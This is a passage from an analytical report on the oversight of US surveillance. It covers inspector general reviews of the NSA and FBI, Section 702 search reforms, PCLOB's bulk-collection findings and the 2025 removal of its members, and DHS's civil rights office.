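Drake also asked the Pentagon's IG to decide whether the NSA had punished him for helping with the audit. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* found that the law protected his help, but that it was "not a contributing factor" in his suspension or the move to dismiss him. The officials responsible said they had not known about his help and had acted because of the FBI's search. That is plausible, but the investigators did not examine Drake's claim that managers had stripped him of duties in 2004 and 2005, much closer to the audit. They considered those events too old to investigate. Common Dreams (2015) reported that Drake's lawyers called the seven-page report "shoddy".

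A more basic problem was that the IG's office was judging a case in which its own conduct was in question. In 2016 John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon who had been responsible for protecting whistleblowers, accused his former superiors of breaking the law to punish Drake, alleging that they had passed Drake's identity to the Justice Department. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) describes how Crane became a whistleblower himself.

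Part of his account has some official support. In March 2016 the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles whistleblower cases, found a "substantial likelihood" that staff of the Pentagon's IG had broken the law by destroying documents related to Drake's prosecution. Eddington described the finding in Just Security, and wrote that the Special Counsel had referred the matter to the Justice Department. The finding falls well short of proving that the office exposed its sources. Still, an audit office depends on insiders who will talk to it, and anyone at the NSA considering that after 2007 had good reason to hesitate.

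### Compliance staff and a civil liberties office

The NSA put much more effort into following rules once the surveillance court was setting them. In 2006, the agency's lawyers had complained that growing demands for information from the court and the Justice Department were taking analysts away from their targets. In 2009, after admitting to the court that it had mishandled phone records, the agency appointed a director of compliance, and by 2013 it had about 300 compliance staff, who trained analysts, checked searches and reported violations. This was a serious response to the confusion of STELLARWIND's early months, when staff broke rules they were not allowed to read. However, Schlanger has criticized the agency for treating legal compliance as a substitute for judging whether a program is a good idea.

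In January 2014, seven months after Edward Snowden's leaks began, the NSA opened a small civil liberties and privacy office to ask that broader question. Its first head, Rebecca Richards, came from the DHS Privacy Office. She reported to the NSA's director and could advise against a program but not block it.

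## The Justice Department's inspector general and FBI data collection

The NSA's inspector general needed White House permission to learn that STELLARWIND existed. The Justice Department's inspector general was in a much stronger position when he examined how the FBI collected phone, internet and financial records, because Congress had ordered the review and was waiting for the results. His reports led the FBI to stop using an improper shortcut for obtaining records. From 2010, however, the FBI's lawyers began restricting what his office could see, and the dispute lasted until Congress changed the law in 2016. When the FBI later misused its power to search intercepted messages for information about Americans, a court and a group of Justice Department lawyers were mainly responsible for correcting the misuse.

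### National security letters

A national security letter is a written demand for customer records that the FBI sends to a phone company, internet provider, bank or credit agency. Proskauer's *Inspector General Eyes Slipups in FBI's Spying Programs* (2007) compares it to an administrative subpoena, because an FBI official signs it and no judge sees it. The FBI can use the letters to get records such as the numbers a person called, but not the contents of the calls. Congress made the letters easier to issue after the attacks of September 2001. By its own count, the FBI made about 143,000 requests from 2003 through 2005.

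When Congress renewed these powers, it directed the inspector general, Glenn Fine, to review the FBI's use of national security letters in two separate periods, according to his testimony, *The FBI's Use of National Security Letters and Section 215 Orders* (Fine, 2008). His office, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), published the first report on March 9, 2007.

Fine's staff visited four FBI field offices and read 77 case files containing 293 letters. They found 22 possible breaches of the rules, some of them potentially illegal (Solomon and Gellman, 2007, *Frequent Errors In FBI's Secret Records Requests*). The FBI had identified none of these itself, and had identified only 26 possible breaches nationwide over the same three years. Four offices are too few to give a reliable national error rate, but the comparison strongly suggests that the FBI was missing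 most of its own violations.

Some errors were technical. In other cases the FBI collected information the law did not allow, or information about people who were not properly under investigation. The inspector general found no criminal misconduct but did find "serious misuses" of the power, according to a passage quoted in FAS's *FBI Committed Numerous Violations in Info Requests*.

The FBI had also given Congress numbers that were too low. The case files held about 17% more letters than the database the FBI used for its reports to the committees, so legislators could not tell from those reports how often the FBI used the power.

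The worst problem involved "exigent letters". Three phone companies had placed employees inside the FBI unit that analyzed phone records. FBI staff gave these employees letters that cited an emergency and usually promised that a subpoena was on its way, and the companies handed over the records at once. According to Truthout's *Watchdog Says FBI Broke Law*, the letters were meant for use in extreme circumstances until a subpoena could follow. Often there was no emergency, and no subpoena was being prepared. The first report counted 739 such letters, covering more than 3,000 phone numbers.

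DOJ OIG covered the subject in a separate report, *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters and Other Requests* (2010), and saw more than the FBI's own lawyers and managers had. FBI staff had used even looser methods, asking for records by email, by phone, in person and on post-it notes. As late as April 2007, neither the FBI's general counsel nor the head of its counterterrorism division knew that phone company employees were also providing a "hot number" service without any legal process. In some sworn statements to the surveillance court, agents had written that phone records came from national security letters when they had come from these informal requests. DOJ OIG found no evidence that any FBI lawyer had noticed this before the investigation.

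On the day of the first report, the FBI defended national security letters as "indispensable" in its *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007). It banned exigent letters that month. Later it required a lawyer to review each national security letter before it went out, built a system to count them and set up a compliance office. It also went through the phone numbers in the exigent letters to decide which records it could lawfully keep. In testimony reproduced by Criminal Justice Online (2010), the FBI's general counsel said the bureau had checked every number, even though about half of the disclosures either were not prohibited by law or were justified by a clear emergency.

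In March 2008, the second report found that misuse had continued, according to JURIST's *FBI national security letters review report* (2008). The report covered letters from 2006, before the FBI had made any of its reforms, so the finding does not show that the reforms failed. The report could give only an early opinion on the new controls.

The FBI kept the power, and the inspector general had not tried to take it away. He had a lot of influence over how the FBI used it because his findings became public immediately, the attorney general endorsed them, and congressional committees held hearings. The Pentagon's auditors had none of these advantages when they criticized Trailblazer in a classified report.

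### Six years of argument over records

For years the FBI gave the inspector general's office sensitive records without argument, but in 2010 FBI lawyers began to object. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight told senators in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "All Means All"* that the lawyers cited laws restricting the release of grand jury material, wiretapped conversations, consumer credit information, tax records and other files. The lawyers also began reviewing requested files before releasing them, to decide what the office could have.

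One of those laws was section 626 of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which authorizes a type of national security letter. The FBI was therefore citing that law's confidentiality rule against the office that had exposed the FBI's misuse of the letters.

The acting inspector general sent the department three legal memoranda in December 2011. The department had asked its Office of Legal Counsel, which had written the secret opinion on STELLARWIND, to settle the question, but withdrew the request and did not make another until May 2014. The office's opinion, dated July 20, 2015, came 14 months later.

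The Justice Department's *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* mostly supported the FBI. It concerned wiretaps, grand jury records and consumer credit information. Congress had banned disclosure of each, with exceptions that did not name inspectors general. The Inspector General Act gave the office access to "all" records, but the lawyers thought such general wording was not clear enough to override specific bans. The office could still have the material for many of its reviews, for example when it would help with law enforcement duties, but not for all of them.

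*The Obama Administration's Defiance of Inspectors General*, an analysis by von Spakovsky and Seibler from the conservative Heritage Foundation, countered that Congress had meant the word "all" literally and that the opinion let officials decide what their own investigator could see. The inspector general's side also had a good argument from the structure of the Act. The Act already let the attorney general stop a review to protect sensitive material, but only with written notice that would reach Congress, whereas the opinion let officials withhold the same material without telling anyone.

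The lawyers' reading of the statute was defensible, and grand jury secrecy protects people whom prosecutors never charge. But the practical case for restricting the inspector general was weak. Brian pointed out that there was no evidence of the inspector general's office mishandling sensitive material, and the department itself said it wanted the inspector general to have everything he needed.

Department officials also disputed that the restrictions had done much harm. Testifying for the FBI and the department, Perkins and Uriarte (2015) said they knew of no case in which the office had requested the three kinds of material and never received them, and that such records were a very small part of its requests. Michael Horowitz, who had become inspector general in 2012, objected to the need for permission, which held up reports and could delay public disclosure of misconduct, according to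 Fox Business' *Justice Department inspector general criticizes legal opinion on access to documents*. Both accounts can be true, since the office may have received every page in the end and still lost months on each review. The affected reviews included those of Operation Fast and Furious and of the use of bulk phone records by the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration, according to emptywheel's *OLC Undermines DOJ Inspector General Independence*.

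Congress needed three attempts to fix this. It first put a clause in the 2015 spending law, but the Office of Legal Counsel decided that the clause did not override the three bans. Congress then wrote a stronger clause for fiscal year 2016. The office's *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General* concluded that the department "may (and must)" disregard the bans, but only until the fiscal year ended. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016 made the change permanent for inspectors general across the government. Under that act, only a statute that names inspectors general can limit their access. Enforcement stayed weak, and the homeland security inspector general was fighting over access again in 2025 and 2026.

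### Searching for Americans in Section 702 data

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let the government order US phone and internet companies, without individual warrants, to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. If a targeted foreigner writes to an American, the government gets that exchange too. The FBI receives a small part of the collection, covering about 3.67% of targets in 2024, but its staff can search that part for an American's name, phone number or email address.

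A lawful search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts and be no broader than necessary. For several years the FBI broke these rules on a large scale. Its staff ran searches on people arrested during protests in 2020, on members of Congress and on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) gives these examples and the yearly totals through 2024. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) adds the latest figure, from an FBI letter to Congress.

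| Twelve months ending in November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

One investigation into foreign hackers accounted for the vast majority of the jump in 2021. Until the middle of that year, the FBI's software included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so many people searched it without realizing. The FBI then reversed the default, and the surveillance court saw no other apparent explanation for the steep fall that followed. Much of the decline was therefore probably in searches that nobody had intended to run on this data. At about the same time, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for large "batch jobs", in which agents used one justification for a long list of names.

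### Who made the FBI change

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, not the inspector general's office, discovered the illegal searches, starting in about 2016, through their regular reviews of the FBI's search records. The division had to report every violation to the surveillance court, which had to approve the FBI's search rules each year. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's procedures, as the bureau was carrying them out, violated the law and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches.

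The 2025 review had to identify where each reform came from, because Congress had asked.

| Reform | Date | Main source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason for each search on an American | 2019, tightened in 2021 | Surveillance court |
| Section 702 data excluded by default | 2021 | Justice Department leaders |
| Lawyer's approval for batch jobs | 2021, extended to all in 2023 | FBI, after violations came to light |
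| Senior approval for searches on politicians and journalists | 2022 | Justice Department leaders |
| Escalating penalties for careless searches | 2023 | FBI, after questions from Congress |
| Prior approval for every search on an American, and a ban on most searches purely for evidence of crime | 2024 | Congress |

The history of the written-reason requirement shows how much the court's persistence mattered. At first the FBI let staff choose a reason from a menu. In 2021 the court questioned whether that met the requirement, and the FBI made staff type out the facts. Some still found ways to read the results without entering anything, so in 2023 the FBI began requiring the reason before the search ran. The share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law.

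The inspector general had some indirect influence. A 2019 report from his office found serious errors in surveillance applications from the FBI's investigation of links between the Trump campaign and Russia, and was one reason Attorney General William Barr authorized a new audit office at the FBI the following year. A 2022 audit found that FBI and National Security Division lawyers disagreed about the search standard and that poor communication between them delayed reports to the court, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022). The division then began giving the FBI's lawyers copies of every violation notice, as the audit had recommended. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also made recommendations in 2023, and Congress adopted several of them.

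The National Security Division was formally less independent than an inspector general, because it works for the attorney general and represents the government in the surveillance court. But it reviewed searches continuously and had to report problems to that court, which could refuse to approve the program.

### The 2025 review and the FBI's own auditors

The inspector general's 2025 review was mostly favorable to the FBI. Of about 9,089 searches on Americans in the year after the 2024 law, 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%. Of those, only 68 failed the legal standard itself, including 37 that were typing errors. A March 2026 government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers*, gives a similar rate of 98.9%.

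These rates have two weaknesses. The inspector general's staff relied on the National Security Division's decisions about the searches instead of judging any themselves. The rates also cover only searches that the FBI recorded and labeled as concerning Americans. In August 2024 the division learned of a filter in the FBI's main system that let users pick out the messages of one person in contact with a target. The division decided that using the filter counted as a search. But the system had not recorded these searches, so the lawyers could not tell how often the FBI had used the filter to search for Americans without approval or a written reason. The FBI turned the filter off in early 2025 and restored it later that year with the proper controls.

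FBI officials were more worried that the controls had gone too far. Several witnesses feared that staff were avoiding useful searches and might miss a threat. They described "audit fatigue" and a fear of "FISA jail", the nickname for the penalties. Requests to search for politicians or journalists could wait weeks or months for approval. The concern about missed threats is reasonable, but the evidence is secondhand, because none of the interviewees who ran searches admitted to holding back. Nobody had studied why the number of searches was still falling.

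The review also examined the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which Barr had authorized in 2020. The inspector general found that the FBI planned to reorganize the office, although press reports in 2025 had described the FBI as closing it. Staff learned in March 2025 that the office would move into the Inspection Division, which investigates employee misconduct, and lose its assistant director. The office's head resigned in April. The reorganization still needed the department's approval when the review came out in October, and the staff said their duties had not changed.

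The office was already understaffed. Its national security unit had three employees, three contractors, and more than a dozen vacancies that a federal hiring freeze in January 2025 had stopped it from filling. The contract that supplied the three contractors was due to end in 2026. The inspector general praised the staff's work, including a dashboard that let managers see searches almost as they happened. But he recommended that the National Security Division keep checking every search on an American, partly because the FBI's auditors lacked the people and expertise to take over. The 2024 law required those checks only until April 20, 2026.

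William Blier was acting inspector general when the office released the review (DOJ OIG, 2025). His staff criticized the FBI but had limited success in getting information and changes from it. Dan Bongino, the FBI's deputy director, whose personal approval was required for the most sensitive searches, declined an interview. The office did not try to compel him, mainly because he had held the job for only about a month of the period under review. The FBI also resisted a recommendation to record the requests its deputy director turned down, arguing that this would take extra resources without protecting privacy, and the inspector general's staff replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

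### The secret ruling and the lapse of Section 702

Search filters came up again in March 2026, when the surveillance court approved another year of collection under Section 702. It did so despite objecting to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, written reasons or records, according to *Senators* (2026), a VPNLab.io article relaying a WIRED report. The ruling is still secret, so the public cannot tell whether the court was objecting to the FBI's old filter or similar tools elsewhere.

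According to its own documents, the government reviews such rulings for release within 180 days. That period ended on September 13. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff accused the administration of breaking the law and demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible by November 6. In November EPIC sued for the ruling's release. Justice Department lawyers had told the surveillance court about the FBI's earlier abuses, and the public had learned of them largely from the court's published opinions. If the government can withhold an opinion past the deadline, the public won't know what the court found wrong with the program while Congress debates it.

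Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, for the first time since 2008. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, reported that an extension had failed in the House amid a separate dispute over who should lead the intelligence agencies. Misuse of the data was therefore only part of the reason for the lapse.

Collection continued. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law allows this until the court's yearly approval runs out, and that companies must still hand over data. The program now depends on the secret March ruling.

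In November the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two senior Democrats on intelligence matters, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, want to do so before the newly elected Congress takes office. One plan would attach renewal to the annual defense bill. Privacy groups oppose that and want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches for an American. As of November 18, Congress had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the bill. The court's one-year approval expires in March 2027.

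## The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board and bulk collection

The inspectors general who examined STELLARWIND and the FBI's national security letters mostly asked whether officials had followed the rules. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has the wider job of weighing the government's need for a counterterrorism program against the need to protect privacy and civil liberties. It can recommend ending a program even if everyone running it obeyed orders. In January 2014, a majority of its members recommended ending the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and Congress ended it the next year. In January 2025 the president removed the board's three Democratic members, and the courts have not settled whether he had the power to do so.

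### From White House office to independent agency

The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 recommended a board inside the executive branch to protect civil liberties while the government took on new powers. Congress created one in 2004 and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. Its five members worked under the president's general supervision, and he could dismiss them at any time.

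This arrangement broke down over the board's first annual report to Congress. The White House made more than 200 changes to the text and deleted a passage on antiterrorism programs that intelligence officials had called potentially problematic. Lanny Davis, the board's only Democrat, resigned in 2007. He told Congress that independent oversight "simply was not possible" while the White House treated members as part of its staff, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

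The month after he testified, Congress made the board an independent agency, with the fixed terms and party limit it has today. Congress also deleted the language that had put the board under the president's supervision and let the president dismiss members at will, but it did not add a rule against dismissal.

The new board then had no members for more than four years. The old members' service ended in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed nobody until August 2012. The first full-time chair, David Medine, arrived in May 2013. The board needs three members for a quorum, and it fell below that number again from early 2017 to October 2018 and for several months from mid-2021. Only the chair could hire staff, so after Medine left in 2016, the board could not replace departing employees until Congress changed the rule in 2018.

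The board has a broad right to see relevant records held by executive agencies, including classified ones, although Congress put covert action off limits in 2015. It has little power to enforce this right. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the board can complain to the agency's head. The board cannot issue subpoenas itself, so to subpoena a phone company, for example, a majority of its members must ask the attorney general to do it. The attorney general can refuse, but must explain why in writing and notify the judiciary committees.

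Nobody has to follow the board's advice, and no program needs its approval. Congress gave it about $3 million for fiscal year 2014 and just under $14 million for 2024, enough for a few dozen employees at most. But it must publish as much of its work as secrecy allows. No law required the same of the Pentagon auditors who criticized Trailblazer.

### Testing the phone records program case by case

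The NSA began collecting phone records in bulk under STELLARWIND, and from May 2006 it did so under orders from the surveillance court. The orders were based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorized terrorism investigation. Every day, phone companies gave the NSA records showing which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years.

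An analyst who had reasonable grounds to link a phone number to terrorism could look up every number in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers, then the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 75 contacts, the third step would reach more than 420,000 numbers.

Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the program in June 2013, about a week after Medine took office. Thirteen senators from both parties asked the board to investigate. Officials were telling Congress that NSA surveillance had helped in 54 terrorism cases, but only 12 of those involved the phone records. The board examined classified details of those 12 cases. For each, it asked what the records had added, and whether investigators already had the same information or could have got it another way.

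Most of the claims looked weaker after this review. In the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the program supplied a previously unknown phone number for one of the plotters, but the FBI already knew about the man. The strongest case was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The phone records brought him to the FBI's attention, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

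The majority concluded that the program had not made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation" in any case involving a threat to the United States. It accepted that the records had some value, such as showing that foreign plotters had no contacts in the United States, but thought this did not justify keeping a record of nearly everyone's calls. The finding is fairly convincing because the agencies had submitted these cases themselves and had every reason to choose their best ones.

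The majority also found that Section 215 did not authorize the program, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any particular investigation when the NSA collected them.
- If almost every call record in the country counted as "relevant", the word would no longer limit anything.
- The orders made companies hand over future records every day, and nothing in the law provided for that.
- The law let the FBI obtain records, and these went to the NSA.

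Two Republican members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented. They thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable, and pointed out that judges on the surveillance court had repeatedly accepted it. They would have kept the program and added safeguards. They also objected to judging the program so heavily by its past successes, since a tool for tracing a network quickly might be useful only after the next attack. This is a weakness of the case-by-case method, which cannot measure how useful a program would be in a future attack. But the same argument would justify collecting almost any data, and by then the court-approved program had been running for more than seven years.

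All five members agreed on most of the other recommendations, including keeping the records for three years instead of five, limiting searches to two steps, and letting outside lawyers argue against the government in the surveillance court.

### How much credit the board deserves

Snowden's disclosures mattered more than the board did. The board had no members for most of the time the program ran in secret under court orders, and the senators asked for the board's review because of the leaks. In December 2013, a separate group of experts appointed by President Obama also recommended that the government stop holding the records. On January 17, 2014, six days before the board published its report, Obama announced that he would end the program in its existing form and adopted the two-step limit immediately, though the board had already briefed him on its conclusions.

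Congress took far longer. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorize the program. The law was due to expire weeks later, so legislators who wanted to keep its other provisions had to vote on a bill. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2, and bulk collection stopped that November. From then on the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those within two steps of a number that the surveillance court had approved.

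The board's main contribution was a detailed public account that other institutions could use. The appeals court agreed with the board's reading of the statute, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia lists four other appeals court rulings that drew on its reports. In one of them, the judges noted that many Section 702 procedures remained secret and took their description of the program largely from the board. Judges can rarely get such facts from anyone else except the agency whose conduct they are reviewing.

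In 2020 the board reviewed the program that had replaced bulk collection of phone records. It found that the NSA had spent about $100 million on the program over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which contained information the FBI did not already have. The NSA had already shut the program down, partly because phone companies kept sending records the agency had no right to receive.

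### Two reports on Section 702

The board applied a similar test to Section 702 and found much stronger support for the government's claims. In its July 2014 report, it found about 30 cases in which the collection had supplied the first lead to a previously unknown terrorist or plot. This finding makes it hard to attribute the board's phone records report simply to a dislike of surveillance.

| | July 2014 | September 2023 |
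|---|---|---|
| Overall judgment | Lawful at its core and valuable, with some features close to the constitutional limit | Valuable and worth renewing, but a serious risk to privacy |
| Main recommendations | Written reasons for choosing targets and for searching on Americans | Approval from the surveillance court before agencies read what a search on an American has found |
| Split | Unanimous on the core program; two members wanted court approval for searches on Americans | Three Democrats for the report, two Republicans against |
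| Result | Agencies adopted nearly all of it, at least in part | Congress rejected court approval but accepted several smaller changes |

In 2014, only Medine and Patricia Wald, a former appeals court judge, wanted to require court approval for searches on Americans. By 2023, after years of improper FBI searches, three members did. The two Republicans, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, agreed that the FBI needed tighter rules and proposed their own reforms, but they thought court approval would slow urgent work and make the country less safe.

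In April 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement by a vote of 212 to 212, but Congress tightened the FBI's internal approvals. It also repealed the NSA's option to resume collecting messages that only mentioned a target, a practice the agency had stopped in 2017.

The 2014 report has the better adoption record partly because it recommended smaller changes. Most of its recommendations let the agencies run the program much as before, with more paperwork. The 2023 majority wanted to give a court control over a tool that the FBI valued, but the board was advisory and could only use persuasion. The board's party-line split probably made persuasion harder, since supporters of the FBI's position could cite two of its members.

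### The removals and the loss of a quorum

On January 21, 2025, a White House official emailed the board's three Democrats and asked them to resign within two days or lose their positions. The email gave no reason. Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair, had about a week left to serve. Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer, had a term running to January 2028. Edward Felten, a computer scientist whose term was about to end, could stay until January 29, 2026 unless the Senate confirmed a successor sooner. President Trump had nominated both LeBlanc and Felten during his first term.

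The White House dismissed all three that week, the same month it removed the inspectors general. When LeBlanc asked for a copy of the official order, the official answered that the email was the order. The dismissals left Williams as the only member.

With only Williams left, the board lacked a quorum and could not open new projects. It had been working on a report about face recognition in airports and a new one on Section 702, which would lapse in 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The government argued in court that Williams and the staff could continue projects that the full board had opened, and could publish reports under their own names. That would keep the board somewhat useful as a source of facts, but a staff report does not carry the votes of members from two parties.

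LeBlanc and Felten sued in February 2025, and Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them on May 21. The law contained no explicit rule against dismissal, but he found one implied in the board's structure and purpose, and gave weight to Congress's removal of words from the law in 2007. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes him as writing that if the president could dismiss members freely, they would be "beholden to the very authority" they were meant to oversee. He ordered the board to treat both men as members.

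The White House replied that the Constitution lets the president remove people "who exercise his executive authority", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). On appeal, the Justice Department made a narrower argument about the 2007 law. MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reported the department's argument that, because the text contains no clear protection against removal, it is implausible that Congress created a limit while rewriting so much of the statute. Congress knew how to write such a limit, because it had done so for many other agencies.

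On July 1, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), three D.C. Circuit judges suspended Walton's order until the appeal was over. They reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's removal power. The Supreme Court had occasionally read an unwritten restriction into a statute, but only for bodies that decide cases, and the board decides none. The judges also thought it more disruptive to make a president work with officials he had removed than to keep those officials out during the appeal.

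The appeals court had planned to hear full arguments on October 28, 2025. On October 1 it took the case off the calendar to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

### What the Supreme Court decided in Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. By statute, the president could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Slaughter in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld this limit on removing FTC commissioners.

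On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss them. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States, all of which the court considered executive. The court struck down the protection against dismissal and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

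An argument about accountability underlies the constitutional history. Voters can punish a president for an agency's mistakes only if the president controls the agency. The majority thought that officials whom the president cannot dismiss are often more obedient to Congress. The three dissenters answered that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887 and that the Constitution does not mention removal by the president.

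The dissenters also complained that the majority had left the reach of its ruling unclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the court let members of the Federal Reserve Board keep their protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct history. The court declined to define executive power or to decide what happens to bodies that have no such power.

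### Whether the ruling reaches a board that only advises

The opinion offers LeBlanc's side some support. The majority acknowledged that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not fall under its rule, and that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with Congress's own work. It also cited an older case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can count as help for Congress. That description fits PCLOB well, since it makes no rules, brings no lawsuits and reports to Congress at least twice a year. The Brennan Center's James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to preserve the board's independence.

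The government can cite the same pages, where the justices added that Congress may not "foist those agencies upon the President". PCLOB's statute places it in the executive branch. The board advises the president as well as Congress, and it has inside access to the secret programs it examines. In 2025, the appeals court had already noted that the board's members report only to the president, and it considered them senior executive officers for that reason.

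The board's members have a much stronger constitutional case than Slaughter had, but their statute doesn't explicitly protect them from removal. The FTC's did, so the justices only had to decide whether that protection was valid. LeBlanc first has to show that his protection exists. The board's lack of power helps him argue that Congress could protect its members, but it weakens his claim that Congress did so, because courts have implied such protection only for bodies that decide cases. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit refused to imply it for members of the Administrative Conference of the United States, another advisory body. The court could therefore rule for the president without saying how far *Slaughter* extends. Congress could then test that question by adding an explicit limit on removal to the board's statute, although a president would probably veto the change.

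The D.C. Circuit heard argument on November 17, 2026 about the removal of members from two government boards (Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). By early December, the court had not announced a ruling on PCLOB.

The answer comes too late for Felten. When he won in May 2025, he could have served until January 29, 2026, at the latest. The appeals court suspended the order within six weeks, and that date passed while the case was waiting for *Slaughter*. LeBlanc could still return if he wins before January 2028, but he would need two colleagues for the board to act as a body. A legal protection that an official has to enforce in court after being dismissed may do nothing for the reviews under way at the time of the dismissal.

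The quorum rule made the damage worse. An agency with too few members cannot act, so an administration that wants less oversight can get it by dismissing a watchdog's members or by nominating nobody. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum requirements to restrain agencies after *Slaughter*, which makes sense for a regulator whose orders Congress wants to limit, but not for a watchdog.

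The European Union's rule for data protection officers avoids the delay by requiring an outside regulator's consent before an early dismissal, so the officer keeps working during the dispute. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot impose such a rule for a presidential appointee who exercises executive power. It is still unsettled whether Congress could impose one for an appointee who only gives advice.

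## Homeland security's civil liberties and privacy offices and the Mobile Fortify face recognition app

The president disabled the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) by dismissing three of its members. Two months later, the secretary of homeland security laid off nearly all the staff of the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties (CRCL), which investigates civil rights complaints against the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). By June 2025 immigration agents were using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from a photo of their face. A privacy questionnaire stated that the app needed a full privacy impact assessment, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did not carry one out. After the questionnaire became public, DHS moved to keep all later questionnaires secret.

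### How CRCL worked

CRCL reported a staff of "more than 150 people" in its annual report for fiscal year 2023, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *DHS Removed 100 Civil Rights and Civil Liberties Records*. Most were lawyers.

The law required other parts of DHS to consult CRCL on certain subjects, including drones and the purchase and use of artificial intelligence. It also required the department to give CRCL's head access to any material and staff the head considered necessary for the job. Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) sets out these powers on behalf of three groups that sued to save the office. The duty to consult meant that CRCL was involved when DHS wrote a policy, but CRCL could not veto the result.

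CRCL first had to offer each complaint to the DHS inspector general, who kept two of the 3,104 that arrived in fiscal year 2023. CRCL investigated some of the rest itself and sent others to the agency concerned, such as ICE or Customs and Border Protection (CBP). That agency then had to report its findings to CRCL, according to DHS's *CRCL Compliance Branch*. If CRCL thought an agency should change its practices, it sent a memorandum with recommendations and asked for an answer within 120 days. The agency could agree, agree in part or refuse.

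Agencies did sometimes agree with CRCL. A religious charity on the Mexican border complained that CBP was deporting migrants straight from hospitals, including one still wearing a gown and slipper socks. After CRCL investigated, CBP accepted most of its recommendations and changed its policy in 2024.

CRCL also changed how ICE used face recognition. After reports that ICE had searched the photos of millions of Maryland drivers, CRCL investigated and ICE agreed to new oversight, according to the news organization ProPublica. The change was limited, because the inquiry came after the searches and ICE kept the technology.

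DHS's broadest rule on face recognition was a September 2023 directive that covered every use of the technology in the department. It prohibited officials from using face recognition for indiscriminate, wide-scale surveillance or to target people "solely for exercising their Constitutional rights." Because of the word "solely," an agent could still scan a protester and cite some other reason. It is unclear how much of the directive CRCL or the Privacy Office wrote, so the Maryland inquiry is better evidence of CRCL's influence.

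### The closure in March 2025

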